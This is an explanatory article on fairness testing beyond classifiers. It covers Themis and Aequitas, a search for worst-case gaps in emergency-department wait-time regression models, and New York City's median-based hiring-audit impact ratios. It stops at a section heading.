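# Fairness testing beyond classification: regression, recommendation, reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning

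## What fairness testing is and why it grew up around classifiers

Fairness testing is the practice of running a machine-learning system on chosen inputs to find out whether it treats individuals or groups unfairly. It is a branch of software testing and takes most of its vocabulary from that field. Organisations use machine-learning systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail, and several of these systems have treated people differently by race or sex. In *Fairness Testing* (2017), Galhotra, Brun and Meliou recount that in 2016 Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods, often when every surrounding neighbourhood qualified. The software did not use race as an input, but other inputs correlated with race were enough to produce this result.

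Fairness testing is a young field. The updated version of *Fairness Testing*, a survey by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), covers 100 papers up to 2023, 89% of them published since 2019. Most of the methods in those papers test classifiers. A classifier is a model that gives each input one of a few labels, such as approve or deny, so its output either changes or stays the same.

A fairness test has four parts: a system under test, a set of inputs, a test oracle and a report. The system under test is a trained model or deployed service. Sometimes the tester can look at its training data or inner workings, but 53% of the surveyed papers use only its inputs and outputs, which is called black-box testing.

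An ordinary software test can check the output for a single input, but a fairness test needs at least two inputs. This is because unfairness lies in how one person's treatment compares with another's. The tester therefore prepares inputs describing pairs of people, or sets of people from different groups.

The test oracle is the rule that decides whether an observed output counts as a failure. Oracles are hard to define for machine learning, because if the bank could write down the right decision for every possible applicant, it would not need a model. Testers get around this by checking a relation between outputs. A program that computes the sine of a number should return the same value for x and for π − x, so if the two results differ, testers know the program has a bug without knowing the correct sine. Engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. The fairness version is that changing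 only an applicant's sex should not change the decision.

The report shows developers how often the system failed and on which inputs, so they can reproduce the failures and look for the cause.

### Three definitions and one loan model

Whether a result counts as a failure depends on how the tester defines fairness. Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's income, savings, requested loan amount and sex to approve or deny a loan. Here sex is the protected attribute, a characteristic that should not affect treatment without justification. A denotes the protected attribute, X everything else about the applicant, Y the recorded outcome (1 if the applicant repaid) and Ŷ the model's decision (1 if it approves).

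Individual fairness is the requirement that similar individuals receive similar outputs. In its general form it needs two measures of distance, d between people and D between outputs, and it demands for any two people i and j that

D(f(i), f(j)) ≤ d(i, j),

where f is the model. Somebody has to choose d, and people disagree about what makes two borrowers alike. Testers usually avoid the argument by taking the narrowest case, two applicants who are identical except in the protected attribute:

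f(x, a) = f(x, a′) for every x and every pair of values a and a′.

Group fairness is the requirement that a chosen statistic of the outputs or errors be about equal across groups. Demographic parity compares how often each group gets the good outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′).

Equalized odds makes the same comparison separately among those who repaid and those who did not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′, Y = y), for y = 1 and y = 0.

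It therefore needs ground truth, meaning a recorded correct answer against which to score each output. Suppose the bank tries its model on 200 past borrowers whose repayment it knows:

| Group | Borrowers | Repaid | Approved among those who repaid | Approved among those who did not | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 60 | 48 (80%) | 4 (10%) | 52% |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 6 (10%) | 38% |

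The model satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses demographic parity by 14 percentage points. If a share r of a group repays, and the model approves a fraction t of those who repay and a fraction u of those who do not, the group's approval rate is rt + (1 − r)u. Equalized odds requires t and u to be the same for men and women. When r differs between them, their approval rates can match only if t equals u, which means the model approves good and bad borrowers at the same rate.

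The table also doesn't show whether any particular woman would have got a loan if she had been a man. Galhotra and colleagues give an example of plain discrimination that the group measure misses. A program approves a random 30% of one racial group and the 30% of the other group who have the most savings. This satisfies demographic parity exactly, even though the program judges the two groups by different rules.

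A model that never reads the applicant's sex passes every test that changes only that field, yet it may reject far more women than men because it relies on income. Counterfactual fairness, a stricter definition, requires also changing whatever the protected attribute would have influenced, such as career history. Those causal links are hard to know, so testers still usually change only the protected attribute.

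### Themis: random applicants, one change

Galhotra and colleagues built Themis, a tool that tests whether changing only a protected attribute changes a program's output. The user supplies the program and a schema that lists each input and the values it may take. Themis then invents an applicant by choosing the unprotected attributes at random, and runs the program once for each value of the protected attribute. If the outputs differ, Themis counts the applicant as a case of discrimination. The causal discrimination score is the share of such applicants. Themis also computes a group score from similar random runs, which is the highest approval rate of any group minus the lowest.

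It cannot try every possible applicant, so it samples until the margin of error

z√(p(1 − p)/r)

falls below a limit that the user sets, where p is the share of failures so far, r is the number of applicants tried and z depends on the desired confidence. For 99% confidence and a margin of five percentage points, 664 random applicants are enough whatever p turns out to be. When the user wants to know which combinations of attributes a program discriminates on, Themis also skips needless work. A program that exceeds the user's threshold for race will exceed it for race and age together, so no larger combination needs testing. In the authors' experiments this cut the number of tests for causal discrimination by a factor of 148 on average, though a few very large savings pull that figure up (the geometric mean is 26).

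Angell, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *Themis*, demonstrated a later version on a ten-line loan program with a planted fault. The program approves green and orange applicants only if they earn more than $50,000. It refuses applicants of other races who earn between $50,000 and $100,000 and approves the rest, including the poorest. Themis reported 66.9% causal discrimination by race and listed pairs such as an approved orange man and an otherwise identical blue man who was refused. Race decides the outcome in the low and middle income brackets but not in the top one, so the true figure is two thirds if the brackets come up equally often. On the same assumption, the program approves each race in two brackets out of three, so the group score for race is zero even though the program discriminates against green and orange low earners and against middle earners of other races.

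Galhotra and colleagues found something similar in real models. They tested 20 versions of eight decision systems trained on two public datasets, one of census records and one of German credit records. Earlier researchers had designed 12 of the 20 to avoid discrimination. One of these, a decision tree trained not to discriminate by gender, had a group gap of only 0.52% between the genders, yet changing the gender alone altered the prediction for 11.27% of inputs. Changing race alone altered it for 38.40% of inputs, though the tree's designers had not tried to prevent discrimination by race.

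Themis computes these scores on applicants it generates by drawing each attribute independently, so some of them could hardly exist. A bank may care more about its actual customers. Themis can use a realistic sample instead if the user provides one, but the reliability of the scores then depends on the quality of that sample.

### Aequitas: search where failures cluster

Random testing wastes effort when failures are rare. If 1% of all possible applicants reveal discrimination, a random sample of 500 has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them, but it will include only about five. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presented Aequitas, a tool that uses the first few failures to find more.

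It works in two stages. The global search resembles Themis: draw a random applicant, create every version of that applicant that differs only in the protected attributes, and keep the applicant if two versions I and I′ satisfy

|f(I) − f(I′)| > γ,

where γ is a threshold that the user picks. The local search starts from each applicant the global search has kept. It chooses an unprotected attribute, moves it one step up or down, repeats the check, and carries on from the altered applicant. The simplest version makes these choices at random. A second version keeps count of which direction has tended to produce failures and favours it, and the most elaborate version learns which attributes are worth changing too.

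The local search assumes that the model is robust, as most trained models are, meaning that a small change to the input rarely changes the output much. If flipping the gender changes the decision for one applicant, it will probably also change the decision for an otherwise identical applicant who works an hour more a week.

Udeshi and colleagues tested Aequitas on six classifiers that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. On a support vector machine designed to be fair, 3.45% of randomly generated inputs revealed discrimination, compared with 70.32% of inputs from Aequitas's most elaborate search. On an ordinary support vector machine, the figures were 0.18% and 1.22%, a large relative gain, although nearly all the generated inputs still revealed no discrimination. Aequitas was also faster, taking 208 seconds to find 10,000 discriminatory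 inputs for a small neural network, while random testing took 6,157 seconds.

The 70% figure overstates how often the "fair" classifier discriminates, because the search concentrates on areas where it has already found discrimination. To estimate the actual rate, Udeshi and colleagues used uniform random sampling, which gave 3.86%. The experiments also covered only one protected attribute and one dataset, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how often it will.

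Search-based testing uses an optimisation algorithm to find the inputs or groups on which a system fails worst. Software engineers had long used it on ordinary programs, and Aequitas was, as far as its developers knew, the first tool to apply it to the fairness of machine-learning systems. The tester writes an objective function that scores each candidate input, and the algorithm searches for high scores. A genetic algorithm combines and mutates its best candidates over many generations. A particle swarm moves a set of candidates through the space of inputs, steering each towards the best points found so far. Many later tools kept Aequitas's two stages and improved the search within them. One approximates the model with a decision tree and then works through the tree's branches. According to *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a broad survey, it produced 3.72 times as many successful test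 cases as Themis across 12 benchmarks. Another, for neural networks, moves each input towards the decision boundary, where the model's label changes, because flipping a protected attribute is most likely to change the result there.

### How far the literature leans

Chen and colleagues listed the tasks researchers had used to test their methods. Of the 100 papers, 49 used income prediction, 33 credit risk and 26 the prediction of crime or reoffending. Two used recommender systems, and one used waiting times in an emergency department. Many papers used several tasks, so the counts overlap.

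In *Search-Based Fairness Testing*, Mamman, Imam and colleagues (2023) reviewed a narrower set of 20 studies of search-based fairness testing published up to August 2023. Most concerned classification, and only two dealt with group fairness. The review described regression and recommendation as little explored, and reinforcement learning and unsupervised learning as under-explored. One of the studies, by Xie and Wu, did use reinforcement learning, but as a testing tool. They trained an agent to find discriminatory inputs to a classifier.

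A newer review, *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025), classified 95 studies from a search updated in September 2025. It confirms that the old datasets still dominate. The Adult Census Income dataset appears in 48 of the studies, German Credit in 37, and COMPAS, a set of records about reoffending from one county in Florida, in 30. The four most widely used fairness measures all compare how often groups get a favourable or correct label. The mapping does not show how much attention regression or recommendation has gained since 2023, because it does not sort studies by kind of learning and it includes work on repairing unfair models as well as testing them.

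All these figures count work labelled as fairness testing or software fairness. Chen and colleagues left out papers that define fairness without testing for it, and researchers on recommendation or clustering often publish fairness measurements under other names. The focus on classifiers is real, but it partly reflects which researchers call their work testing.

### Why classifiers came first

Fairness testing grew up around classifiers mainly because they make the test oracle simple: the tester runs the model twice and checks whether the two labels match. Galhotra and colleagues wrote that the equality of the two outputs "is itself the oracle", which allowed them to automate the whole procedure. Their definitions also include a distance function δ, which takes two outputs and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how far apart they are. They explained why other systems would need one, using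 the example of Orbitz, a travel site whose software had led Apple users to higher-priced hotels. Deciding whether two orderings of hotels differ enough to matter requires knowledge of hotels. For the rest of the paper, they assumed yes-or-no outputs.

The threshold γ in Aequitas illustrates the same point. Udeshi and colleagues coded the two income labels as +1 and −1, so the difference between two outputs is always either 0 or 2. They set γ to zero, but any value from zero up to just below two would have flagged exactly the same applicants. When the output is a number of minutes or dollars, the choice of threshold determines which differences are flagged.

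Classifiers also tend to come with ground truth. A lender eventually learns who repaid, so one can train a model on some of those records, test it on similar ones, and compute equalized odds. But Chen and colleagues point out that the people or algorithms that assigned the labels may have been biased, and that the COMPAS data reflect how the police worked in one place over two years. A model can agree with such records equally well for every group and still reproduce their bias.

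The available datasets are another reason fairness testing grew up around classifiers. German Credit covers 1,000 people and the census data about 45,000, small enough for any laptop, and both list sex alongside a yes-or-no answer. A researcher with a new method can download them and compare results with a decade of earlier papers. This convenience has shaped the problem to some extent. Income is a number, but the census task became a classification task because the dataset records only whether a person earns above or below $50,000. Missing data cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Chen and colleagues also list public recommendation datasets, such as the MovieLens film ratings, that include users' gender and age. Those datasets have no rule for when a single list of films is unfair.

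A fairness test that compares only a classifier's labels can miss large effects of a protected attribute. Most classifiers compute a score first and then apply a cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5 and the tester changes the sex recorded for two applicants. The first applicant's score goes from 0.51 to 0.49, so the decision flips and the test records a violation. The second applicant's score drops from 0.95 to 0.55, a change twenty times as large, but the test records nothing because both scores lead to approval.

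Using the label is defensible if the applicants only ever see the decision, because the first one lost a loan and the second lost nothing. This is no longer true if someone uses the score for anything else. If a bank sets interest rates by the score, or raises its cut-off to 0.6 next year, the gap that the label hid affects what applicants receive.

### Where the classifier test breaks

A regression model predicts a number, such as minutes of waiting, so requiring identical outputs no longer works as a test oracle. Changing a patient's sex will usually move the prediction slightly if the model uses that field at all, perhaps from 42.0 minutes to 42.1, and nearly every such model would fail if any difference counted as a failure. The tester must either set a limit on the acceptable difference or drop the pass mark and search for the largest difference the model can produce. A later test of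 emergency waiting times took the second approach, with Themis and Aequitas as baselines. Group measures also have to change, because numeric predictions have no approval rate. Testers can instead compare groups by average prediction or average error. Ground truth is still available, since the hospital knows how long each patient waited.

Both the outputs and the inputs of recommender systems make fairness testing difficult. A recommender chooses and ranks items to suit each user, so a difference between two users' lists is not by itself evidence of unfairness. Many recommenders also work from a history of clicks or purchases and have no field for sex or age that a tester could change. Chen and colleagues report that some researchers turn the problem back into classification by treating a place near the top of the ranking as the favourable label. This lets them test for demographic parity,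 but it ignores the rest of the list. The tool FairRec instead searches for the groups of users whom the system serves worst.

Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to train a policy, a rule that chooses an action in each state. One complete run of the policy is an episode. The classifier test assumes that each input leads to one output, which doesn't affect later inputs. A policy's action, however, changes the next state. For example, if a lender refuses someone today, that person may have a weaker credit record when they apply again. If the tester runs the policy twice and changes the protected attribute at the start of one run, the two runs may soon pass through different states, so a step-by-step comparison is no longer meaningful. Small differences can also add up over an episode even if no single action looks unfair. Testers also usually have no record of what the right action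 would have been.

In unsupervised learning the system finds structure in data that carry no correct answers, so the data don't supply the Y that equalized odds requires. Clustering sorts people into groups by resemblance and gives each group an arbitrary label. Cluster 3 is no better than cluster 5, and a second training run may swap their numbers, so a changed label or an equal share in each cluster means little until someone uses the clusters. A learned representation turns each person into a list of numbers for other models to use, and any harm shows up only in those models. Anomaly detection is closest to classification, because the detector scores how unusual each input is and often applies a cut-off. If someone has labelled a set of examples for the test, the tester can compare error rates between groups much as for a loan model, even though the detector was trained without labels.

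## Emergency department waiting times: the largest gap a regression model can produce

A regression model can estimate how many minutes a patient arriving at an emergency department will wait for a doctor. Walker, Jiarpakdee and colleagues (2021) built such models for 12 Australian hospitals in *Emergency medicine patient wait time multivariable prediction models*. They could not say whether the models were biased against any group of patients because they knew of no reliable way to test for bias in healthcare data, for which they cited a personal communication from Aldeida Aleti of Monash University. A year later, Aleti and several members of Walker's team published a test and tried it on the same 12 models. *Search-based fairness testing for regression-based machine learning systems* (Perera, Aleti and colleagues, 2022) presents it as the first fairness test designed for regression.

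Patients act on a predicted wait, even though it doesn't change their place in the queue. If the estimate is too long, they may put off urgent treatment or go to a less suitable clinic, and if it is too short, they may stay and not get treatment in time. Perera and colleagues therefore want two equally urgent patients who arrive at the same moment behind the same queue to get similar estimates, whatever their gender, country of birth or Indigenous status.

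### Why a count or an average is not enough

Counting changed outputs doesn't help here, because nearly every predicted wait changes a little when the protected attribute changes. A threshold can classify each gap as acceptable or not, and Perera and colleagues used one of 10 minutes when they ran Themis and Aequitas as baselines. But counting the gaps above a threshold ignores their size. If one model has an 11-minute gap for 100 patients and another has a 45-minute gap for 50, the first looks twice as bad. If all of a third model's gaps are 9.9 minutes, none are counted.

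An average takes size into account. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, proposed one as a penalty to apply while training a linear model:

f₁ = (1 / n₁n₂) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ) (w·xᵢ − w·xⱼ)².

The sum covers every pair of one person i from the first group and one person j from the second, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. A linear model predicts w·x for a person with attributes x, so the last bracket is the difference between the pair's predictions. The weight d is smaller the further apart their recorded outcomes y are. For numeric outcomes, Berk and colleagues rescaled y to a standard deviation of one and used d = exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). A pair with the same outcome then counts in full, a pair one standard deviation apart counts 37%, and a pair two standard deviations apart counts less than 2%. The penalty is high when the model makes different predictions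 for people from different groups who had similar outcomes.

Squaring each difference before adding them stops opposite gaps from cancelling. Berk and colleagues also give a group version that averages the differences and then squares the average, so gaps that favour men in some pairs can cancel gaps that favour women in others.

Even the stricter version can hide an extreme case. If 1,000 pairs all count in full, and 999 of them differ by one minute while one differs by 45 minutes, the average squared gap is 3.02. A model that gave every pair a gap of about 1.74 minutes would score the same.

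This is Perera and colleagues' main objection to Berk's measure, and it is sound, although they describe the measure loosely. They say it compares inputs that are similar except in the protected attribute, but Berk's pairs are real people who may have little in common except their outcomes. Their copy of the formula also omits the model weights w, so it subtracts one person's attributes from another's instead of comparing predictions.

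Berk's measure also requires recorded outcomes, which Perera and colleagues' test does not, and it understates the problem when a model repeats past unfairness. If a hospital used to keep one group waiting longer, otherwise similar patients from the two groups have different recorded waits, and d gives those pairs little weight. Perera and colleagues could not have computed the measure, because the patient records were too sensitive to share and they had only the trained models.

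### Fairness degree

Perera and colleagues propose to report the largest gap and call it the fairness degree:

D = max |f(x, a) − f(x, a′)|,

where f is the model, a and a′ are two values of the protected attribute, and the maximum runs over every possible patient x and every pair of values. A higher fairness degree means a less fair model.

Two patients aged 54 walk into an emergency department at seven on a Monday evening. The triage nurse puts both in the same category, and the same six people are ahead of them. They differ only in that one is a man and the other a woman. If the model predicts a wait of 35 minutes for him and 50 for her, this pair has a gap of 15 minutes. If no other such pair has a larger gap, the fairness degree for gender is 15 minutes.

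A model passes a threshold test of γ minutes on every possible input exactly when D is at most γ. The tester therefore doesn't have to choose γ before starting, but somebody must still decide afterwards whether a gap of D minutes is acceptable.

### How the search works

The models take 19 inputs, far too many to try every combination, so Perera and colleagues search for the largest gap with a genetic algorithm that starts from 100 random patients. The algorithm is designed to raise a score called fitness, which is the gap between the model's predictions for the same patient with two different values of the protected attribute.

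Checking every value would be slow. Country of birth has 293 values, so each patient would need 293 predictions, and there are 42,778 possible pairs of countries. Instead, the program caches the pair of values that produced the largest gap so far. For each new patient, it uses the cached pair half the time and two random values otherwise. When a pair produces a larger gap, that pair replaces the cached one.

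The program then combines existing patients into new ones. It picks the parents at random but favours patients with large gaps. Three times out of four it applies crossover, which swaps each attribute between the two parents with a probability of one half. Crossover might combine a 70-year-old who came by ambulance at 3 a.m. with a 20-year-old who walked in at noon to produce a 70-year-old who walked in at 3 a.m.

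Mutation changes each attribute of the two children with a probability of 70%. In one child, the new value can be anything in the attribute's range, so the search can reach patients unlike any already tested. In the other, the new value must lie between the parents' values, which keeps the search near patients that already had large gaps. Neither crossover nor mutation changes the protected attribute.

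The program adds a few random patients to each generation because, in early trials, the search tended to get stuck on patients whose gaps were larger than those of similar patients but not the largest overall. It pools old and new patients and keeps the 100 with the largest gaps. Finally, it runs a local search from the patient with the largest gap, moving each attribute one step up or down and keeping any change that widens the gap. Aequitas makes similar small moves but treats every gap above its threshold as equally good, so its search does not favour a 45-minute gap over an 11-minute one.

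### What it found at 12 hospitals

Each hospital had its own random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The 12 forests were trained on 1,388,509 visits from 2017 and 2018. Perera and colleagues tested country of birth, Indigenous status (six values) and gender (four values) separately. They compared their search with Themis, Aequitas, random testing and symbolic generation, which approximates the model with a decision tree. They gave each method two hours per run and repeated each run 20 times because the methods depend on chance.

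The table shows the largest gap, in minutes, that each method found in its median run, for some of the 36 combinations of hospital and attribute.

| Hospital and attribute | Genetic search | Random testing | Aequitas | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5, country of birth | 44.81 | 27.86 | 20.64 | 23.16 |
| H7, country of birth | 43.87 | 37.58 | 34.36 | 34.53 |
| H10, country of birth | 8.73 | 8.73 | 8.71 | 8.71 |
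| H7, Indigenous status | 48.85 | 45.45 | 46.85 | 37.75 |
| H9, Indigenous status | 16.92 | 16.92 | 16.92 | 16.92 |
| H1, gender | 20.41 | 3.53 | 20.08 | 19.99 |
| H3, gender | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The largest gap varies widely between models. In its median run, the genetic search found a largest gap of less than a minute for 11 of the 36 combinations and more than 10 minutes for 10 others. For gender, only the model at H1 had a gap of more than 10 minutes. Counting only gaps above that threshold would probably have given the other 11 hospitals the same score of zero for gender, although their largest gaps ranged from about 10 seconds to five minutes.

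The headline figures overstate the case for the search itself. Perera and colleagues report an improvement of up to 111% over the best existing approaches, but that figure compares the search with Aequitas at H5, where random testing did better than Aequitas. The search beat random testing there by 52%. Its median exceeded that of random testing by more than a minute in only nine of the 36 combinations.

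Perera and colleagues also count the hospitals where their method was better by a statistically significant margin and with a large effect size. For country of birth there were 10, including H10. Their effect size is the probability that a run of one method beats a run of the other. At H10 it was 1.00, meaning that their method won every comparison, but the two medians differ by less than 0.01 minutes (0.6 seconds), which is too little to matter to any patient.

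The baselines Themis and Aequitas were also at a disadvantage because they are designed to count or collect violations, not to find the largest gap. Aequitas tries every value of the protected attribute for each patient, and Themis does the same but stops once it finds a gap above the threshold. Because there were 293 countries to try, they tested only about 100 patients in two hours, while the genetic search and random testing each tested more than 14,000.

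Aequitas also starts its local search only after finding a gap above the threshold. In 26 of the 36 combinations, even the genetic search found no gap of 10 minutes or more in its median run, so Aequitas can rarely have got past its random first stage there. Symbolic generation did worst. It queries the model thousands of times to explain each prediction, so it tried only eight test patients per run on average.

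Trying every value takes much less computation when an attribute has only four. This probably explains the result for gender at H1, where Themis and Aequitas came within half a minute of the genetic search and random testing fell far behind. The cache is most useful for attributes with many values, though the experiment compares whole methods and doesn't isolate the cache's contribution.

### What a worst case can and cannot tell a hospital

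Anyone with the model can reproduce a gap that the search finds by entering the same two patients. Failing to find a larger gap is much weaker evidence that none exists. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that the true fairness degree may be higher than the one they find, so their figures are lower bounds. For country of birth, a run draws a random pair of countries for roughly 7,200 patients, so it can try at most about a sixth of the 42,778 pairs, and most of those only once. When several methods stop at the same figure, as they did at H10, the true maximum is probably close, but a hospital that needed a guarantee that no larger gap exists would have to analyse the model's trees directly.

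The two patients may also be people who could not exist, because the search starts from random combinations of attributes and mutation adds more. One of the 12 hospitals treats only children, for example, so a model trained on its records has no sound basis for predicting a 70-year-old's wait. If the largest gap involves such a patient, it is an oddity of the model that harms no real patient.

Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory*, measured how unrealistic random inputs are. They used nine datasets common in fairness research, none about waiting times. They scored generated records from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the records were harder to tell from real ones. Records with independently drawn attributes scored 0.15 or less on every dataset. Records from two generative models, which had learned from the real data how attributes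 go together, scored between 0.05 and 0.78. Learning from real data usually makes generated records much more realistic, but doesn't guarantee that they will be realistic.

Perera and colleagues discuss a related worry, that outliers in the data might distort a maximum, and answer that outliers had been removed from the hospital data before training. But Walker and colleagues removed visits with extreme recorded waits, which does not address unlikely combinations of inputs or rare values. The smallest hospital had 45,314 training visits, and some of the 293 countries of birth must have appeared only a handful of times, if at all. A few long waits among patients from those countries could produce a large gap.

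The forests' median error ranged from 22.6 minutes at the most accurate hospital to 44.0 at the least accurate. Patients and others whom the team consulted had wanted predictions accurate to within 30 minutes. A 45-minute gap between the predictions for two otherwise identical patients is about as large as the median error at the least accurate hospital.

The fairness degree also doesn't show how many patients have a large gap. The model at H5 might produce its 45-minute gap for one imaginary patient or for every tenth real one, and the two cases call for very different responses. Perera and colleagues plot the gaps of a minute or more among the patients that each method generated, but the genetic search is designed to fill its population with bad cases, so those plots are little guide to how common such gaps are among real patients. Because D is an absolute value, one has to look at the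 pair of patients that produced it to see which got the longer estimate.

Finally, a gap in predicted waits is not always an error. If a hospital makes one group wait longer, an accurate model will predict longer waits for that group. Equal predictions would mislead the patients whom the hospital already treats worse. The fairness degree cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model predicts a difference that doesn't exist, because it doesn't use the recorded waits. Comparing the model's errors between groups would help, but that requires the recorded waits.

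Perera and colleagues justify focusing on the worst case by comparing it with the safety analysis of real-time systems. Engineers who design a car's braking software need to know its slowest possible response, because a good average doesn't protect a driver when the brakes respond slowly. Emergency doctors likewise see their department as a safety net for everyone, so a prediction that leads one seriously ill patient to go home is a failure, however well the model does on average.

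The analogy is reasonable for a rare but serious error. It fits less well with another remark in the same paper, that bias affects health "more like a thousand cuts rather than one big event". An average reflects many small gaps that always disadvantage the same group, but a maximum does not. Perera and colleagues accept that each measure has strengths, and a hospital with access to the model and the records has good reason to compute both measures.

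It is unclear how much the predictions affect patients at these hospitals. Perera and colleagues describe the software as in use across Melbourne, but Walker and colleagues report that only one of the 12 hospitals displayed predictions during their study, and those came from an earlier in-house model. Walker and colleagues also found that triage category, hour of arrival and the recent average wait accounted for most of the forests' predictive power, and that simplified models using only the top-ranked inputs were about as accurate as the full ones. A hospital could therefore probably leave out all three protected attributes with little loss of accuracy.

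### Later work: realistic people, expected frequency and groups

A worst-case test is more useful if it draws on plausible people and indicates roughly how often to expect a large gap. Monjezi and colleagues try to do both with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates, for example, the hottest day to expect in the next century from a few decades of records. They take the real people in a dataset, switch the protected attribute and record how much the model's output changes. To check whether the largest gaps are regular enough to extrapolate from, they divide the standard deviation of the k largest gaps by their mean, for every k from 10 to 50. The result must stay below 1 + 1/(4k). If it doesn't, they use a generative model to add realistic people and repeat the check. Once the gaps pass, they fit a curve to the extremes and calculate the return level, which is the largest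 gap to expect in a given number of uses.

One of their models is a neural network that predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. On average, switching race raised the predicted probability of a high income by 0.03 for black people and lowered it by 0.04 for white people. Over 1,000 uses, they expect the largest increase to be 0.42 for a black person and 0.14 for a white person. A hospital could use the same kind of figure, measured in minutes, for the largest gap in predicted waiting time to expect among its next 1,000 arrivals.

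The study also supports Perera and colleagues' distrust of averages. When Monjezi and colleagues applied a standard repair algorithm to the census model, the average difference in error rates between the races fell from 0.05 to 0.02. But the largest gap expected in 2,000 uses rose from 0.47 to 0.81 for black people and from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people. Across four repair methods and 40 combinations of model, dataset and protected attribute, worst-case discrimination increased in 35% of cases.

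Extrapolation was possible for 76 of the 80 groups examined, but there is no ground truth for the extremes, and the estimates hold only for people who resemble the training data. The procedure works on the sizes of gaps and could in principle handle gaps measured in minutes, but the experiments tested only classifiers, whose scores lie between 0 and 1. The procedure also needs real records, which Perera and colleagues didn't have.

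Both methods switch an attribute that the model takes as an input, so they would find nothing if a hospital removed country of birth from its model, even if preferred language carried much of the same information. Li, Park and Dao Duc (2025), in *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models*, offer a test that still works in this situation, because it compares groups of real people. The tester chooses a criterion, such as equal average predictions or equal average errors, and computes

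T = inf W²(P, Q), over all Q in F.

P is the distribution of the observed data, and F contains every distribution on which the model would meet the criterion. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data points must move to turn P into Q without anyone changing groups. T is zero if the model meets the criterion. Li and colleagues work out how large T is likely to get by chance, which gives the test a p-value.

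They tried it on six models that predict the final grades of Portuguese secondary school students, on a scale from 0 to 20, without using gender, so switching a student's gender could not have changed any prediction. Yet for grades in Portuguese, five of the six models predicted averages 0.25 to 0.38 points higher for girls than for boys, and the test found a significant difference for all six. It found no significant difference for mathematics. A significant result shows only that a gap is unlikely to be chance, and a third of a point out of 20 may not matter much. Large gaps for individuals can also cancel out in the averages, so this test complements a search for the worst case but cannot replace it.

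Another emergency department study, *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*, predicts whether a wait will be prolonged rather than how many minutes it will last. It covers adults of medium urgency at one hospital with about 120,000 emergency visits a year. Because the output is a category, the usual classifier measures apply, but a wait just past the cut-off counts the same as one that lasts hours longer.

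## New York City's hiring audits: comparing groups on a score

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The auditor normally works from a list of scores that the tool has already given to real applicants, together with their sex and race. This differs from the search for the largest gap in predicted waiting times, where the tester could run the model and enter the same person twice with one attribute changed.

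The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. If the tool selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group. The result, called the impact ratio, expresses demographic parity as a ratio instead of a difference. The law sets no minimum ratio, but people in the field often borrow the four-fifths rule from federal employment guidelines and treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

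Many tools only give each applicant a score, and the employer chooses the cutoff. These tools have no selection rate of their own, so DCWP had to find something else to compare across groups.

### From average scores to the median

The first draft of the rule, from September 2022, compared averages. Morgan Lewis' *New York City Proposes New Rules to Clarify Law* (2022) quotes its definition, which amounts to

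impact ratio = average score of the group / average score of the highest-scoring group.

Three months later, DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022) replaced the average with a scoring rate, and the final rule kept it:

scoring rate = share of the group that scores above the median of the whole sample,

impact ratio = scoring rate of the group / highest scoring rate of any group.

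The median is the middle score among all applicants. The auditor compares the sexes, racial and ethnic groups, and combinations of the two, such as Black women and Hispanic men.

The final rule includes an example in which a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". Of the 92 men, 54.3% score above the median, compared with 44.7% of the 76 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.82. Differences are much larger among the smaller groups. Only 25% of Asian women score above the median, compared with 75% in the two groups with the highest rate, so their ratio is 0.33. One of those two groups, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, has only four members, so a single applicant can move its rate by 25 percentage points. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but these four men make up 2.4%.

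### Eight applicants

Suppose a tool scores eight applicants. Group A gets 10, 20, 61 and 62, and group B gets 40, 50, 90 and 95. The median is 55.5, halfway between 50 and 61. Two of the four people in each group score above it, so both scoring rates are 50% and the impact ratio is 1.0. The draft rule compared average scores instead, which are 38.25 for A and 68.75 for B, giving a ratio of 0.56.

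An employer who interviews the two highest scorers takes both from B. The table shows what happens for every possible number of interviews.

| Interviews | From A | From B | Impact ratio for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

The median rule uses only the row for four interviews. Apart from the row where everyone gets an interview, it is the only one where the groups do equally well. If the tool sent only the top two candidates to the employer, the auditor would have to compare selection rates, and A's ratio would be zero. The same ranking can therefore get the best possible result or the worst, depending on whether the employer or the tool applies the cut-off.

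The ratio of averages does better in this case, but it depends on where the scale starts. If the tool added 100 points to every score, nobody's rank would change, but the ratio would rise from 0.56 to 0.82 and pass the four-fifths rule. Holistic AI's *Disparate Impact in Bias Audits* gives a similar example and adds that one extreme score can move a group's average into the acceptable range. Neither problem affects the median rule, because it uses only the order of the scores.

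### Why the city chose the median

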